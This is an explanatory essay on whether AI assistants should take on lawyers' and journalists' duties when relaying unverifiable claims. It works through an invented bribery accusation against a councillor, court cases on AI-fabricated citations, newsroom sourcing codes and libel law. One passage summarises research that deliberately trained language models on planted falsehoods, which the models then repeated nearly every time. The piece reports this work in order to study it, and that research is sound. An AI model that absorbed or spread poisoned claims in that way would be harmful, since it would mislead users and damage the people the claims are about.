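# Should AI Assistants Inherit Professional Duties of Care When Relaying Unverifiable Claims?

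## What it means to pass on an unverified claim

Lawyers, journalists and legislators often repeat what other people have told them. A lawyer puts a client's account of a car crash into a court filing, and a legislator reads a constituent's letter aloud in a debate. They often cannot confirm these claims, and each profession has rules about when its members may repeat them, how they must label them and how they must correct them. AI assistants such as ChatGPT now repeat other people's claims too. They run on large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict which words come next. They belong to no profession, so none can expel them. Whether the professional rules should still apply to them depends first on what an assistant is doing when it passes on a claim.

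In an invented case, someone posts anonymously on a local forum that Dana Reyes, a town council member, took money from a builder. No record confirms or refutes the accusation. A user then asks an assistant what is known about Reyes.

### Asserting, reporting and making things up

If the assistant answers that Reyes took money from a builder, it asserts the claim, and as Benton and van Elswyk explain in *Hedged Assertion* (2020), an assertion commits the speaker to the claim being true. A word like "reportedly" weakens that commitment by pointing to a kind of evidence that listeners usually regard as unreliable. They note that a speaker can sensibly say "Reyes reportedly took money, but I don't know whether it's true," but not the same sentence without "reportedly". On their account, which some philosophers dispute, a speaker needs to know a claim to assert it plainly, and hedging signals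 that the speaker doesn't know it.

A report distances the speaker from a claim more than a hedge does. "An anonymous poster accused Reyes of taking money" asserts only that the accusation was made, so it stays true if Reyes is innocent. However, *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) describes an experiment by Ross and Pavlick, with 1,500 sentence pairs and 137 verbs, in which both people and an early language model, BERT, tended to take the reported claim as true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* notes that speakers take responsibility for what they assert, and arguably less for what they only imply, which makes attributed reports useful for innuendo.

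A fabricated claim has no original speaker. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023), in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, found that ChatGPT 3.5 falsely described Lemley, a law professor, as accused of misappropriating trade secrets and liable for it. In their explanation, a basic language model continues a text in the likeliest way, and the likeliest continuation of a question about someone's misconduct is some misconduct. Lemley writes about trade secrets, so the model produced an accusation about them. A model has plenty of text to draw on for famous people, but is more likely to make things up about little-known ones, such as town councillors. GPT-4 did not make the same accusation, so models differ in how readily they fabricate. Fabricated stories can include invented quotations from reputable newspapers, so they may read like careful reports. The only way to tell the two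 apart is to find out whether anyone made the claim before.

Philosophers disagree about whether a chatbot can perform any of these acts. Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, argue that an asserter must be open to sanction by the people it deals with, and that language models fail this test. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, prefer to call chatbots "proto-assertors", a status partway to asserter. *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) argues, partly from introspection and partly from how people quarrel with chatbots and cite them, that ordinary users treat the output as testimony. Treating it that way is enough to damage Reyes, whether or not the chatbot has asserted anything.

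### Unverified, unverifiable and false

A claim is unverified when it could be checked but the speaker has not checked it. It is unverifiable when no evidence available to the speaker can confirm or refute it. Whether a claim is false depends on the world, not on the speaker's evidence, so an unverifiable accusation can still be true.

Suppose the poster had written that Reyes voted for the builder's planning application in May. That claim would be unverified, but the assistant could settle it in ten minutes by checking the council's records. It can't settle a claim about a cash payment that left no trace, because another hour of searching would only add to the list of places where it found nothing. The strength of that evidence depends on whether a real bribe would have shown up in those places, and an empty court register is weak evidence about a bribe that nobody has prosecuted. Once someone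 has shown a claim to be false, further checking doesn't help, and the speaker needs to stop repeating the claim and correct it.

"Unverifiable" always means that a particular speaker can't verify the claim at a particular time. A prosecutor might be able to inspect the builder's accounts, and a leak next year might settle the question for everyone.

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) warns against replacing missing evidence with a number. For questions that nobody knows how to settle, it suggests treating overconfident statements, which can include exact probabilities, as negligent and allowing statements with enough caveats. Its example is someone who has weighed all the evidence and declares that God is exactly 72% likely to exist, which implies that there is little point in looking further. Saying that there is a 60% chance that Reyes took the money has the same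 fault.

### Three routes into an answer

A claim in an assistant's answer can come from training text, pages retrieved during the conversation, or the user. The assistant's access to the source differs greatly across these three cases.

Claims are hardest to trace when they come from training text. The model keeps patterns from the pages but only scattered fragments of the pages themselves. Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, argues that training passes on the patterns of human testimony but no general link to the record a claim came from, or to whether anyone can still check it. Outside researchers also struggle to trace claims, and *NanoKnow* (2026) calls it an open research question where in the training data a model picked up a given fact. So if the forum post went into the training text, the model might repeat the accusation years later with nothing to show that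 it began as an anonymous post.

Language models can reproduce false claims from their training text. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained eight models on planted falsehoods, and at the reported dose the models selected the planted answer to a direct question 95.8 to 100% of the time. They also trained models on misleading Facebook posts about the 2019–20 Australian bushfires. The output of those models still included the claim that police had arrested people for arson, even when the posts' inflated figure no longer appeared.

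A user could ask the assistant where its answer came from. *Context or Knowledge* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) tested how four models respond to this question. In a typical run, a model reads a one-sentence document stating that the capital of France is Tokyo, answers "Tokyo", and, when asked whether the answer came from the document or its own knowledge, attributes it to the document. Deleting the document from the model's working memory after it answered but before it was asked about the source, or swapping in an irrelevant document at that point, never changed the reply. The researchers then replaced the stored internal state of the question and answer with the state from another run that had the same words but a different document. In every eligible run, the reply about the source changed to match the run that supplied the state. The models were evidently using a trace left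 while answering. This is encouraging, but the trace only distinguishes the document from the model's own knowledge. It doesn't identify the page that knowledge came from, and the researchers do not claim that such reports are accurate in general.

Retrieval gives the assistant far more to work with. The system runs a search and places the pages it finds in the model's input, where the address, date and byline may all be visible. Reynolds lists ways this can go wrong, including an out-of-date index and a passage cut in half. Even when retrieval works, the page may reveal little about the source. For Reyes's accuser, it gives only a username and a date. Philosophers of testimony disagree about almost exactly this case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one camp holds that a listener needs positive reasons to trust a speaker, while the other holds that a listener may believe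 people unless there are grounds for doubt. The first camp's stock objection is that it seems gullible to believe an anonymous blogger on an arbitrary website.

A person can relay a claim successfully without knowing that it is true. The encyclopedia's example is Stella, a creationist teacher who doesn't believe in human evolution but reads the relevant textbooks and teaches it. Critics of the view that only a knower can pass on knowledge say that her pupils do learn it. An assistant drawing on a good reference work may be in Stella's position, but as far as anyone can tell, the Reyes post has no such source behind it.

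A claim's source affects whether models accept it. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight models (which anyone can download) conflicting facts about fictional people and things, each attributed to an invented source. The models favoured government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. Repeating the less credible source's claim could reverse the preference. This matters for Reyes, because five accounts copying one post are still one source. Most of the models rarely chose "Can't be answered", though they had no information that could settle the conflict. In *The SMeL Test* (2025), researchers told models to ignore an unreliable source while summarizing, and no model did so every time. GPT-4o used the source between a fifth and a third of the time. Both experiments used models that are now old, and newer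 ones may do better.

When a user supplies material, the assistant has only the text and the user's account of where it came from. The user might be a curious voter, the original poster or Reyes. Assistants that keep notes between conversations add a further danger, because the software shortens what it stores and drops the qualifiers first. *FACTWASH* (Kwon, 2026) found that 55% of stored notes drawn from conversational hearsay lost the claim's standing (who said it, how sure they were), against 7% of those drawn from business email. A follow-up, *Explicit, Not Longer* (Kwon, 2026), had models compress 60 claims into very short notes, with the doubt written either in brackets or in a labelled field. Haiku 4.5 preserved the doubt 14.4% of the time when it was in brackets and still only 30.3% when it was in a labelled field. A user who mentions in March that "someone online says Reyes took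 money" could find in June that the assistant treats the claim as fact.

### Care, candor, sourcing and retraction

A duty of care is an obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid harming others. Whether someone meets it depends on their conduct rather than the outcome, so a careful speaker has met the duty even if they turn out to be wrong.

The law imposes this duty only narrowly on people who make statements about others. Henderson and colleagues cite *Randi W.*, a 1997 case in which a student sued the former employers of a school administrator who had sexually assaulted her, because their glowing references had helped him get the job. The California Supreme Court held that someone who writes a reference owes third parties a duty not to misrepresent the facts if doing so creates a substantial, foreseeable risk of physical injury. To protect frank communication, it found no duty of care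 to third parties without such an injury or a special relationship, so a rumour about a builder's finances would not create one.

Evans and colleagues define a "negligent falsehood" as a statement that is unacceptably likely to be false, where an AI system could feasibly have recognized this. That judgment takes into account the information the system had and what current AI can do. Relying on an outside source is not negligent if there were good reasons to believe it. An anonymous post without supporting evidence gives no good reason to believe it, so stating as fact that Reyes took the money would be negligent even if it were true.

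Three narrower duties make the idea more specific. The candor duty requires a speaker not to mislead, including about how much the speaker knows. The sourcing duty requires checking where a claim comes from and telling the audience. The retraction duty requires correcting or withdrawing a claim after learning that it is wrong. A speaker can meet one duty and fail another. For example, an assistant that links to the forum post has named its source, but it is not fully candid if it omits that a search for support found nothing.

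How strict the sourcing duty should be is debatable. *No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act* (2026) proposes that in high-stakes matters an AI system should assert or deny a claim only when it can show grounds that an auditor can check and the public can contest. Otherwise it should return "Undetermined". The duty to retract may never apply to an unverifiable claim, because it begins when the speaker learns that the claim is wrong.

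### Four answers about Dana Reyes

The assistant might state the accusation as fact: "Dana Reyes is a town councillor who took money from a builder." The anonymous poster gains most, because the answer leaves out the accusation's doubtful source. If the accusation is false, Reyes and the builder suffer and voters act on an error. Even if it is true, voters are right only by luck and can't say how they know.

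An attributed report would read: "Reyes is a town councillor. An anonymous poster on a local forum has accused Reyes of taking money from a builder." The user learns that the accusation exists and that it comes from an anonymous post, but not whether anyone has looked into it. A resident or reporter could follow it up, which would be useful if it is true. But many readers will believe the accusation, so the report harms Reyes even if it is false. Under libel law's republication rule, anyone who repeats a defamatory claim is also liable as if they had made it.

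The assistant could add what it checked: "A search of council minutes, the register of interests, court records and local newspapers found nothing that confirms or refutes this. A payment of this kind might leave no public record." The user then knows how far the evidence goes. If the accusation is true, the user can still follow it up, though Reyes gets some undeserved benefit of the doubt. If it is false, Reyes is treated more fairly than in the plain report, but more people have still heard a charge that nobody can disprove. The answer is also longer, and Evans and colleagues worry that users will come to ignore caveats if every statement carries them. The assistant must also have actually done the search, since an invented check would be worse than none.

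Last, the assistant could describe Reyes's seat and committees and leave the accusation out. This is the best option for Reyes if the accusation is false. If it is true, the omission still benefits Reyes, along with the builder, but harms the voters. Henderson and colleagues see a similar danger in heavy liability, because a company could tune its model to produce only positive content about people, which would hide real misconduct by public figures. Yet silence is easier to defend than it first appears, because the user asked what is *known* about Reyes, and the accusation is not known. If the user had asked whether Reyes took a bribe, leaving the post out would be much harder to defend as candid.

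There is no serious argument for the flat assertion, and the plain report's only advantage over the fuller one is that it is shorter. The hard choice is between the fuller report and silence. It depends on how to weigh a voter's interest in knowing about a possible bribe against the reputation of a councillor who may be innocent.

There are three competing views of what an assistant owes when it passes on an unverified claim. The first is that assistants should have the same duties that lawyers, journalists and legislators already have. The second is that AI systems should have a new duty of truthfulness, along the lines that Evans and colleagues propose. The third is that the matter should be left to ordinary law, such as defamation and negligence, applied to the companies and people behind the answer.

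## What lawyers owe when they repeat what they cannot confirm

State ethics codes for American lawyers mostly follow the Model Rules of Professional Conduct, drafted by the American Bar Association (ABA), and their rules on truthfulness mainly forbid lying. The Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which govern civil cases in federal courts, also require lawyers to look into a claim before they file it. This duty matters more for unverified claims, because a lawyer who never checks a claim can usually repeat it without lying.

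### Statements to a court

Model Rule 3.3 covers what lawyers tell a court. Nebraska has adopted it almost word for word in *§ 3-503.3. Candor toward the tribunal*, which the Nebraska Judicial Branch publishes with comments. A lawyer may not knowingly make a false statement of fact or law to a court, or offer evidence that the lawyer knows is false. A lawyer who reasonably believes that evidence is false, but doesn't know it, may choose whether to offer it. The exception is a criminal defendant's own testimony, which the lawyer must allow unless the lawyer knows it will be false.

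A lawyer may therefore pass on many doubtful claims, as long as they don't know the claims are false. Under the comments, lawyers should resolve doubts about evidence in the client's favour. But they can't ignore an obvious falsehood, and a disciplinary board can infer from the circumstances that a lawyer knew a claim was false.

The comments also distinguish a client's claims from the lawyer's own. A complaint, the document that opens a lawsuit, ordinarily presents the client's assertions, so the lawyer who drafts it doesn't need personal knowledge of its facts. A lawyer who personally vouches for something, in a sworn statement or in open court, must know that it is true or believe it after "a reasonably diligent inquiry". Judges and opponents know this convention, so they read a complaint as one side's story even when no sentence in it begins with "my client says". Readers of an AI assistant's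 answer have no such convention, so they may take the accusation against Dana Reyes as fact unless the assistant explicitly attributes it.

Rule 3.3 also requires a lawyer to correct a false statement of material fact or law that the lawyer made to the court. If the falsehood came from the client or from a witness the lawyer called, the lawyer first urges the client in private to withdraw or correct it. If the client refuses, and quitting the case is impossible or wouldn't undo the damage, the lawyer must tell the court, even if that reveals a client's secret. The judge then decides whether to inform the jury, declare a mistrial or do nothing.

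This duty lasts until an appeals court upholds the final judgment or the time for review passes. According to the State Bar of Arizona's *ER 3.3 Candor Toward the Tribunal*, it still binds a lawyer who has left the case. Some places give more weight to the client's secrets. Under the D.C. Bar's version, a lawyer who learns that an earlier statement to the court was false must correct it unless the correction would reveal protected client information. In both versions, a claim that stays unproven never triggers the duty.

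### Statements to everyone else

Under Model Rule 4.1, a lawyer representing a client may not knowingly make a false statement of material fact or law to a third person, such as an opposing party or an insurer. The comments in the Nebraska Judicial Branch's *§ 3-504.1. Truthfulness in statements to others* add that a lawyer can commit misrepresentation by affirming another person's statement that the lawyer knows is false. So a lawyer who knows that a client's accountant lied can't avoid responsibility by writing "as my client's accountant has confirmed". Half-truths and some misleading omissions count as misrepresentation too. But a lawyer generally has no duty to volunteer relevant facts to the other side, so Rule 4.1 is much weaker than a full duty of candor.

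The word "knowingly" sets a low bar in both rules, because it means actual knowledge. *II. Applicable Ethics Rules*, a chapter on lawyers' covert investigations, explains that a lawyer who knows a statement is false breaks Rule 4.1 even without intending to deceive anyone. A lawyer who has no idea whether the statement is true is much safer. Suppose a lawyer reads the forum post about Reyes, makes no calls and writes to the builder's bank that Reyes took the money. That is reckless and may break other ethics rules, but the lawyer didn't know the accusation was false. Checking could only create trouble under Rule 4.1, since it might show that the accusation is false. A test based on knowledge is also awkward to apply to language models, because researchers dispute whether they know anything.

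### Rule 11 and the labelled claim

Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 11 closes much of this gap by requiring a signature. At least one lawyer, or the party if there is no lawyer, must sign every pleading, written motion and other paper (Richmond, 2025). The court must strike an unsigned paper unless someone promptly fixes the omission.

Whoever signs, files or later argues from a paper certifies that it has no improper purpose, such as harassment, and that its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it. They also certify that its factual claims have evidence behind them and its denials have a basis. This certification rests on a belief "formed after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". That standard is stricter than "knowingly", because a lawyer who honestly believes a claim can still break the rule by not looking into it. When judging whether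 an inquiry was reasonable, courts consider how much time the lawyer had and whether the client was the only source of the facts, so a lawyer hired the day before a deadline can rely on a client's story more than one who has had six months.

Rule 11 lets a lawyer file a claim that still lacks evidence after a reasonable inquiry, if the filing identifies it as such ("specifically so identified") and the claim will likely have support after further investigation or discovery. Discovery is the stage of a lawsuit when each side can demand documents from the other and question witnesses under oath. Lawyers usually mark such claims with the words "on information and belief".

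If lawyers could file only what they could already prove, many true claims would never get to court. People who take bribes, for example, don't publish the evidence, and a plaintiff often can't get it without a court's power to demand bank records. So a lawyer can legitimately file an unproven claim if they label it as unproven and sign a statement that proof will probably turn up.

The label isn't enough without that prediction. The committee that added the allowance in 1993 warned that it gave no licence to make claims without any factual basis. A party that has had a reasonable chance to find support and has found none must stop pressing the claim, though it need not formally amend the complaint. Rule 11 therefore goes further than Rule 3.3, which only requires lawyers to correct what they know is false. Requiring parties to drop claims they can't support is a sensible way to deal with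 accusations that nobody can ever disprove.

Rule 11 also gives lawyers 21 days to withdraw or correct a challenged paper. An opponent who wants sanctions must first send the request to the other side, and can file it with the court only if the lawyer hasn't withdrawn or corrected the paper in that time. A judge who notices the problem independently can demand an explanation without waiting.

### Lawyers who filed invented cases

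Judges have had many occasions to apply these rules to lawyers who used language models. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), an injury suit against an airline, the plaintiff's lawyer Steven Schwartz did the research with ChatGPT, which made up court decisions. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed and filed the result without reading any of the cases. According to Judge Castel's sanctions order, LoDuca had checked the document only for style and grammar. Schwartz had looked for the full text of one decision, *Varghese*, and couldn't find it, but he testified that he had thought, "ChatGPT is finding that case somewhere."

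A ban on knowing falsehoods might not have covered the original filing, because Schwartz believed the cases were real and LoDuca never thought about them. Castel held that a careless inquiry may be merely unreasonable, but that signing without any inquiry was "an act of subjective bad faith", as quoted by Legal Dive. That finding mattered because in New York's federal courts, a judge must find more than carelessness to impose Rule 11 sanctions that the opponent didn't request.

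The lawyers then made things much worse by standing by the fake cases. Avianca's lawyers reported on March 15 that they couldn't find most of the cases, and in April Castel ordered LoDuca to produce them. LoDuca filed excerpts of the fake decisions, and the truth didn't begin to emerge until May 25. Castel wrote that the record would "look quite different" if the lawyers had admitted the truth in March or April. He fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to Mata and to the judges whose names appeared on the fake opinions. The lawyers defending Schwartz and the firm handled their own error much better. According to a footnote in the order, they accidentally listed three of the fake cases in their brief but caught the error and fixed it promptly. Castel called it an innocent mistake.

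In July 2024 the ABA issued Formal Opinion 512, which applies the existing ethics rules to generative AI. Lawyers must check what an AI tool produces, and how carefully depends on the tool and the task. They must also review citations before filing anything in court. Lawrence (2025), in *Synthetic Thought*, calls the opinion broad but necessarily shallow. He also doubts that anyone can say exactly what the ABA meant by an earlier statement that lawyers must understand how AI "produces results", but a lawyer can look up a citation without knowing why a model produced it.

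English judges took a similar line in *Ayinde v Haringey* (2025), which covered two cases. In one, a barrister had cited five nonexistent decisions in a housing claim against a London council. In the other, a solicitor had relied on the client's own legal research, and 18 of the 45 cases cited didn't exist. The judges held that lawyers must check AI research against authoritative sources, whether they did it themselves or got it from someone else. They treated relaying someone else's invention as misconduct too, and referred both lawyers to their regulators. They found grounds for contempt proceedings against the barrister but chose not to start any. They found no such grounds against the solicitor, because they didn't think the solicitor had known that the cases were fake.

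Fake citations kept reaching the courts in 2026, though less often as the year went on. Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, tracks court decisions about them in a database called *AI Hallucination Cases*. Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, put the total at 2,334 cases in late November. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. At that pace the fourth quarter would end at about 200, though late additions could raise the figure. He largely credits better AI tools for the decline and doesn't consider the problem major. The database mostly covers cases in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, so it omits fakes that nobody noticed.

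In Britain, where courts publish less, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) had counted 100 suspected and confirmed cases by late October. *Bureau Trawl Shared With Guardian Finds at Least 25 England and Wales Court Cases* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that journalists at the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found at least 25 cases from 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other AI problems. One involved evidence rather than law. A police officer had given a mother's interviews to Microsoft's Copilot and asked for a victim statement that would make a judge weep. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026), a blog post quoting the Guardian, describes a senior crown prosecutor who cited a nonexistent precedent, apparently taken from an AI answer to an internet search. Two High Court judges called the explanation "unsatisfactory".

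Penalties range from small fines to losing the case. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had broken conduct rules but issued $3,000 sanctions against only two. The third had received the brief at the last minute and took responsibility for its errors anyway. In New York, a federal judge ended a case as a sanction against a lawyer who had filed false AI citations. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that the judge then ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the problem.

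Corrections often fail as well, and a duty to retract does little good if the person correcting the claim doesn't go back to the source. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawsuit, *Leiske v. Kidd*, in which the defendants pointed out that the plaintiffs' brief contained made-up quotations from real cases. The next day, the plaintiffs' lawyer filed a corrected version that removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of what the cases held. The lawyer chaired the firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had trained more than 200 employees. Brinsa reports that the court ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500 personally and did not penalize the firm. *NCOSE Lawyers Got Caught Citing Fake Cases* (Masnick, 2026) describes another case, in which a legal team's corrected brief contained more fake cases.

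Some courts now state the duty to check in their rules. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites one amended set, which requires filers to verify that their authorities "exist and are accurately cited". Lawyers who use specialist research tools still need to check. The library also cites a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues in which legal tools that retrieve real documents hallucinated 17 to 33% of the time, although those tools are now old.

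*How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) notes that most of the people in Charlotin's database are representing themselves and aren't lawyers. No bar association can discipline them, but in federal court they sign under Rule 11 like everyone else. Their duty to check comes from putting a claim before a court, which is a problem for the view that such a duty only makes sense inside a profession. It doesn't require a licence to practise law, but it does require a person who can sign and pay a fine.

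These cases, however, involved citations, which are very easy to check. Schwartz admitted knowing about free websites where anyone can look up a citation and read the decision. The sanctions show that courts will punish people for not checking what they could have checked, but they reveal very little about claims that can't be checked, such as a claim about a cash payment that left no trace. The allowance for labelled claims matters in those cases.

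### What the rules take from the courtroom

A lawyer's duty to be truthful competes with loyalty to the client. Lawyers don't have to give an impartial account of the law or the facts, and they may present evidence that they think is probably false. The legal system allows this so that every client's case can be presented. An assistant answering a question about Reyes has no client in that sense. The user wants information, and Reyes, who has the most to lose, isn't part of the conversation, so it is hard to see why the assistant should have a lawyer's freedom to pass on doubtful claims.

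A lawyer's duty of confidentiality also yields much more readily to a court's need for the truth than to anyone else's. Under Rule 4.1, a lawyer must reveal a fact to a third person if that is the only way to avoid assisting a client's fraud, unless the confidentiality rule forbids it. Under Rule 3.3, a lawyer must correct a fraud on a court even if that means revealing confidential information. The drafters acknowledge in the comments that exposing a client's lie may feel like betrayal and can lead to a perjury prosecution, but they argue that otherwise a client could force the lawyer to take part in the fraud.

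Lawyers also have a legal protection that most speakers lack. American courts generally give lawyers and parties an absolute privilege for what they say in a lawsuit, as long as it has some relation to the case. Reyes can't win a libel suit over an accusation in a complaint, even if it is false and the lawyer made it out of spite. The privilege doesn't block Rule 11 sanctions or professional discipline. It would be unfair to use lawyers' freedom in pleadings as a model for assistants without accounting for both the immunity and these controls. A chatbot's answer to a curious voter has no such immunity, and people have already sued AI companies for libel.

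The biggest difference is that someone in court is paid to prove the lawyer wrong. In *Mata*, the airline's lawyers noticed the fake cases within two weeks, and the judge then ran a separate search. A lawyer can present a one-sided, unproven claim because an opponent will attack it and a judge or jury will decide. Reyes could respond to a complaint in this way, but has no chance to respond to a private chat because Reyes never sees it.

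Rule 3.3 of the ethics rules is much stricter when the opponent is absent from a hearing. In these *ex parte* hearings, such as those on emergency restraining orders, the lawyer must tell the judge all the material facts the lawyer knows that would help the judge decide, including those that hurt the client. This looks like a better model for an assistant than the ordinary rules for advocates. In the Reyes case, the assistant would report the fruitless search along with the accusation.

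Lawyers disagree about whether their duty of candor applies only when they represent a client. *II. Candor in Context*, a chapter on the duty, argues that lawyers who represent themselves owe a court the same candor, because the court still needs to rely on their statements. The opposing view is based on a comment that links Rule 3.3 to lawyers representing a client. If the duty exists because of reliance, the argument extends beyond lawyers to AI assistants, since people rely on them too.

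### Pleading the accusation against Reyes

Suppose a rival builder lost the planning vote and wants to sue Reyes in federal court, claiming that a bribe decided the vote. The rival's lawyer has only the forum post as evidence. Under Rule 3.3 alone, the lawyer could probably put the accusation in the complaint, because the lawyer doesn't know that it is false and the complaint presents the client's assertions.

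Rule 11 requires more work. The lawyer should question the client, try to reach the poster, and read the council's minutes to see how Reyes voted. If that turns up nothing, the lawyer shouldn't file, since one anonymous post gives little reason to expect evidence to follow. Suppose instead that a former bookkeeper for the winning builder tells the lawyer about a cash withdrawal marked with Reyes's initials. That doesn't prove a bribe, but the lawyer can point to records that might. The complaint could read: "On information and belief, Reyes accepted money from the builder before the vote. Plaintiff expects the builder's accounts to show the payment." Separately, the complaint would need enough supporting facts to make the claim plausible.

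Once the case is under way, the lawyer can demand the accounts and question Reyes under oath. A claim that no one on the forum could verify may become verifiable, because the court can compel people to hand over evidence. An assistant can use the same careful words, but it has no way to get the accounts. It could go on repeating the claim about Reyes with the word "reportedly" for years without anyone finding out more.

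If Reyes's lawyer sends a Rule 11 request, the rival's lawyer has 21 days to withdraw the accusation or decide to defend it. If the accounts and the testimony show nothing, the rival's lawyer has to stop pressing the claim, even though no one has proved Reyes innocent. If the client admits to writing the post and inventing the accusation, Rule 3.3 requires the lawyer to act, and to tell the court if nothing else works.

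Throughout the case, the privilege protects the lawyer from a libel suit over the complaint. It usually doesn't cover a press conference, so if the lawyer repeats the accusation to reporters, Reyes may be able to sue.

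## What journalists owe when they report an unproven claim

If the rival builder's lawyer does hold a press conference, the reporters there have to decide whether to print the accusation against Reyes. They can't demand the builder's accounts, and no judge will settle the matter for their readers. Newsroom codes set out how much they should check first, and libel law determines what a mistake can cost them. In the United States, the codes require much more checking than the law does when the accusation concerns a public official.

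### Checking before publication

Journalists don't need a licence in the United States or Britain, so their codes are mostly voluntary. The best-known American code, the Society of Professional Journalists' *SPJ Code of Ethics* (2014), says journalists should verify information before releasing it, use original sources where possible, and identify sources clearly so that the public can judge their reliability and motives. The society's members approved a new version in October 2026, with 93% in favour. Its changes cover fairness in reporting allegations, among other subjects, according to SPJ Colorado Pro Chapter's *SPJ revises its Code of Ethics as journalism faces new challenges* (2026). Columbia Journalism Review's *Revising the Ethics Code* (2026) reports that the August draft made journalists responsible for their work whatever technology they used, but left out the term "AI" so that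 the code wouldn't become dated.

Many British newspapers and magazines have signed contracts with a regulator, the Independent Press Standards Organisation, that bind them to a shared code. The current code (Editors' Code of Practice Committee, 2026) requires them to "take care" not to publish inaccurate or misleading information and to distinguish conjecture from fact. A careful newspaper can therefore get something wrong without breaking the accuracy rule. Editors can sometimes justify hidden cameras or intrusions into privacy on public interest grounds, but the accuracy rule has no such exception. A reporter might be able to justify secretly filming Reyes with the builder, but could not use the same defence for misreporting what the film shows.

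Journalists also have this duty when the facts of a breaking story are uncertain. Press Gazette's *IPSO says publishers ‘must take care’ over accuracy of breaking news stories* describes complaints that IPSO upheld against Mail Online, which had reported gunshots at London's Oxford Circus station in a terrorist attack that never happened.

The Associated Press (AP), an international news agency, has more detailed rules and can dismiss staff who break them. Its statement of news values (Associated Press, 2024) allows reporters to use an anonymous source only for facts that are vital to the story and available no other way. The source must be reliable and in a position to know. A manager must learn the source's identity and approve the material, and AP normally requires more than one source. The story must explain why the source wanted anonymity and describe the source as fully as possible,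 and it cannot attribute a claim simply to "a source".

An AP source is therefore anonymous only to readers. The reporter and the manager know who the source is, so they can ask how the source found out and who gains from the story. They couldn't do that with Reyes's accuser. The Associated Press's *When is it OK to use anonymous sources* bans the agency's journalists from quoting social media posts if they don't know the poster's real identity. If that ban extends to local forums, as its purpose suggests, an AP reporter couldn't write the plain attributed report that an anonymous poster accuses Reyes of taking money.

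Knowing the source doesn't guarantee accuracy. In November 2022 AP reported, on the word of one anonymous American intelligence official, that Russian missiles had landed in Poland and killed two people. It corrected the story the next day, because later reporting indicated that Ukraine had probably fired the missile while defending itself. According to the Free Speech Center's *AP fires reporter, reviews sourcing rules after Poland missile strike error*, AP's standards editor then reminded staff that they may rely on a single source only if an authoritative person gives information so detailed that its accuracy is beyond question.

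AP also has rules for repeating another outlet's anonymous material, which is close to what an AI assistant does when it retrieves a news page. The reporter must first try to get the information on the record or at least confirm it independently, and should hold the story if doubts remain. If AP runs the material, it must credit the other outlet and include that outlet's description of the source. An assistant that repeats a newspaper's anonymous claim with a link to the article has followed only the last of these steps.

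Before publishing, journalists should also contact the person they are about to accuse. AP requires "significant efforts" to reach them and a reasonable time for them to answer. If that fails, the reporter must explain in the story what they tried. Under the 2014 SPJ code, journalists should also seek a response diligently. The British code is weaker and only requires a fair chance to reply to significant inaccuracies when there is a reasonable call for one. Contacting Reyes would be fair and would help check the claim. Reyes might have been in hospital on the day of the alleged payment, or might give an explanation that the builder then contradicts.

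### Correcting and updating a story

All three sets of rules require prompt corrections. AP staff must label a correction as a correction, not a "clarification" or a "fix". If the error is from a previous day, AP asks the news outlets that used the story to publish the correction too. On social media, staff should delete a wrong post, acknowledge that they deleted it and publish a corrected version where appropriate.

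British newspapers must correct significant inaccuracies "promptly and with due prominence". IPSO's *Due prominence in printed media* explains that the regulator considers how serious the error was and how prominently the newspaper printed it. A newspaper has to reach thousands of people who may never look at that page again, while a lawyer who corrects a false statement usually needs to tell only one court.

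Under the 2014 SPJ code, journalists should also update information throughout the life of a story. This is more useful than a correction rule when nobody can disprove an accusation. If a newspaper reports that police are investigating Reyes, and the police later drop the case for lack of evidence, the original report was accurate, but readers who find it online still need to know how the investigation ended.

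### Why "sources say" is no defence

Under libel law's republication rule, a newspaper that prints "sources say Reyes took money from a builder" is in much the same position as one that prints the accusation as fact. It can't defend itself by proving that the sources said so, because the issue is whether Reyes took the money. Without this rule, anyone could safely spread a lie by finding someone else to say it first. English law has the same principle, called the repetition rule.

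The difference between asserting a claim and reporting it therefore matters much less in libel law than in philosophy. Attribution can still help show what the newspaper believed, and some exceptions to the rule depend on it.

When a claim can't be verified, the outcome of a libel suit may depend on who has the burden of proof. In *Philadelphia Newspapers v. Hepps* (1986), the US Supreme Court held that even a private person who sues a newspaper over a matter of public concern must prove that the accusation is false. The court accepted that this would protect some speech that is "false, but unprovably so". In England, a publisher that uses truth as a defence must prove that the accusation is substantially true. If a cash payment would have left no trace, Reyes would struggle to win in the United States, while an English newspaper would need a defence other than truth.

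### Actual malice and the failure to check

Since *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), American public officials suing for defamation have also had to prove actual malice, which means that the publisher knew the claim was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The term does not refer to hostility towards the official.

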